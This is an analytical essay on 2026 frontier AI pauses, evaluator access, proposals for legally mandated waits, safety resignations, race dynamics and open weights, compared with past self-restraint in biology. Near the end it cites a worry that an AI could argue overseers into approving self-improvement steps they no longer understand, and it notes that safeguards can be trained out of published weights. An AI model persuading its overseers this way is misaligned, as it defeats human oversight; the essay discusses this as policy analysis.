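Evaluators have not had all the access that was promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee could see. He thinks even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect. Some access is still much better than none. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agreed in October to assess Anthropic from inside. In November it published a finding that AI assistance was making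 the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, which outsiders could not have measured.

In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law requiring outside testing of models and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, with safety research exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

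A 14-day wait would do little on its own to slow research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model doubles the speed of research and the old one makes it 1.7 times as fast, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about two days, and a 90-day wait by about two weeks. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The habit of studying a model before relying on it may be worth more than the lost time.

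In its statement, published a few hours after his essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains the main disagreement, which is that OpenAI would rely on standards agreed among laboratories, whereas Anthropic would rely on law. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures.

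Some people who fear the large companies more than the technology also oppose rules of either kind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, as arguing that Amodei's plan would let established firms write the rules and shut out newcomers. That could happen, but a rule that applied only to the few companies training frontier models would not restrict most start-ups.

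### Whether the companies would stop if everyone did

Amodei still thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

thezvi doubts that the company would recognise that moment, and wants Amodei to answer a simpler question. Would he favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone? The answer matters because the first of the three reasons would disappear in that case, while the other two would remain. Someone who says yes is in a stag hunt and needs only assurance about the others. Someone who says no thinks that going ahead is better for everybody, and no amount of verification will change that.

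Most statements by the companies leave open what evidence would show that control was being lost. OpenAI says in its statement that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But it names no test result that would count as such evidence. Without one, each company would have to judge for itself, and the most optimistic would be the last to recognize a loss of control.

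### People who left

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Conitzer reports. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

The Infobae article compares Coxon with Amodei, whose essay appeared a few days later. They described the danger in much the same way, but Coxon left his job, while Amodei made any real slowdown conditional on other companies. It would be unfair to call Amodei a hypocrite for this. One researcher's departure does Anthropic little harm, whereas by slowing alone Amodei would give up the company's place in the field, and he believes its presence makes the field safer.

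Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned the same year, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

Leike's move shows a weakness of resignation as a form of restraint. The people who leave are usually the most worried, so those who stay are less worried on average, and many who leave join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. Resignation probably has more effect through publicity. Alberto credits Coxon with making concern about AI safety mainstream, though the hacking incidents had already done some of this.

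### How much time one company can buy

According to Amodei, US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. These short gaps limit what one company's restraint can achieve.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it waits six weeks, the next level of capability arrives six weeks later than it would have, and the company keeps half its lead. If it waits a year, the rival gets there three months after the leader would have, and the other nine months of waiting do not delay the technology. If the company in second place waits instead, the technology is not delayed. Once the leading company has used up its lead, it has to get ahead again before another pause can delay anything.

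Open models set a second limit. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them, remove the safeguards with some further training and share the result. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can currently publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. It cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch has more recently put the gap at about four months.

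If that average applies to dangerous abilities too, a company that keeps such a model private has about four months before people can download something similar. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about that long in 2026, from February to June. Amodei said that this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. The gap could be longer than four months when a leading company keeps a model private, because followers learn from using the models they are trying to match.

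Four months is enough for some purposes. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its latest delay. Banks and hospitals could also use a few months' warning to repair software before attackers had equally capable tools. Learning how to make a much more capable system reliably safe will presumably take longer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

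No single company has a lead that long. By his figures, even if all the American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would catch up in 6 to 12 months unless they also slowed down or the chip restrictions held them back further. His proposal therefore depends on governments, and one of them has refused.

He also says he opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently for long, so researchers would have had nothing relevant to study. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about when a delay is most useful, but a less persuasive defence of having carried on. A pause in 2023 would also have given governments more time to prepare, which did not require an advanced model.

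Rivals kept releasing models around the time of the 2026 pauses. Anthropic released one on 22 September, shortly before OpenAI suspended its training, and two more in November. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site and not a strong source. But developers work on a model for months before launching it, so these releases had probably been planned before anyone paused. Finding out whether a rival sped up in response would require knowing when it started its training runs and how large they were, which companies keep secret.

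### The comparison with biology

In May 2026, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, compared AI developers with the scientists who had given up mirror life. It asked why AI had shown no similar restraint, and whether the stakes were too high for the field to follow that example. AI companies have since paused work, which makes the criticism partly out of date, but they have given up only weeks, far less than those mirror-life researchers who abandoned a career's ambition.

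Comparing AI with mirror life also flatters biologists the most, because nobody could yet make a mirror organism and few people expected to profit from one. The other biological cases are closer to AI in some respects.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Edited babies, 2025–26 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | A small number of laboratories | A few groups | Nobody yet | Uncertain, but one scientist has done it | A handful of companies, with others months behind |
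| Cost of the work | An ordinary grant | A grant and a high-security laboratory | Unknown, after years of research | Tens of millions of dollars, to judge by start-ups | Billions of dollars |
| Commercial payoff | None yet, large within a few years | Little | Little that needs a whole organism | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Tens of billions of dollars a year already |
| Choke point | Public grants | Public grants and journals | Grants and suppliers of mirror ingredients | Regulators, clinics and patents | Advanced chips and data centres |
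| Visibility | Good within the field | Poor before publication | Good so far | Poor before a birth is announced | Good for products, poor for training |
| Clarity of the line | Clear | Fairly clear | Clear for an organism, disputed for earlier steps | Clear at pregnancy, vague before it | No agreed line |

The small number of companies supports the analogy with biology. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as recombinant DNA research was in 1974, and Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI alone dominate it. Two companies that both feared the next step would find it much easier to trust each other than twenty would.

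Computing power also looks like a better choke point than most of those in biology. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, whereas a biologist needs nothing so conspicuous to make a virus more dangerous.

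A choke point only helps if the people who control it want restraint. NIH could refuse a grant and spend the money on something else, while a chip maker that refuses a customer loses the sale. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so a supplier's refusal would affect it less. Governments could impose limits on everybody. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it does this to stay ahead, so China would have reason to suspect its motive if it proposed a joint limit on computing power.

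Better methods also weaken the choke point. Each advance in efficiency lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit that covers three companies today may later miss thirty that can train such a model. Two students could afford to copy GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it. Nobody could copy a frontier model on a student's budget today, but the holdouts who matter now are companies and states, which have far more to spend.

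The greatest difference from 1974 is that AI is already a business. The deferred experiments were a small part of molecular biologists' work, and those who deferred them could work on something else for seven months. A frontier AI developer's next model, by contrast, is its main product. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the three months to June 2026, according to 刘, and some of its shareholders were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. A company in that position needs new models to sell, whatever its staff believe.

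Companies also can't simply meet and agree, as the biologists did at Asilomar. Competition law doesn't prevent scientists from postponing experiments together, but it might prohibit competitors from agreeing to slow down their products, so Amodei's second step needs the government's permission.

For these reasons, AI in 2026 is less like recombinant DNA research in 1974 than in the years just after, when university teams were racing to copy the insulin gene and Genentech was working with investors' money outside the reach of NIH's rules. AI companies may now be cautious because they expect legislation, which is probably why Genentech was cautious. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

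The resemblance is only partly encouraging. Compliance became easier for Genentech as NIH relaxed its guidelines, but AI developers have been learning since July that their systems are less safe than they thought, so restraint is likely to become harder for them.

The other objection to the analogy is that nobody has defined what AI companies should refrain from. Conitzer describes his working group's attempt to define self-improving AI. One definition would cover any process in which AI speeds up development of the next model, but that seems to be happening already. Another would cover a process in which people only obtain the hardware or give final approval, and AI does the rest. He fears that these people would approve steps they no longer understood, because the AI had argued that the steps were safe.

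Biologists could at least propose the mirror ribosome as a limit, since nobody would build one unknowingly. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a cap on the computing used to train a single model, which a company or an inspector can measure. The cap would be clear, but as methods improved, a dangerous model would take less computing to train, so officials would have to keep adjusting it.

The reach of Anthropic's 14-day rule depends heavily on its wording. The rule applies to any new model that "advances the frontier" and exempts safety research. The company decides which models and projects fit those descriptions, and research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. An embedded evaluator could check these decisions, and that may prove to be the most valuable result of the September pledges.

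Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted more than 200 people from companies, universities and governments, concluded that self-governance would not be enough and that governments had to set minimum standards for everyone. The biological record mostly supports this conclusion. Researchers kept up voluntary halts for months, but the rules that lasted for decades had the backing of a public funder or a law.
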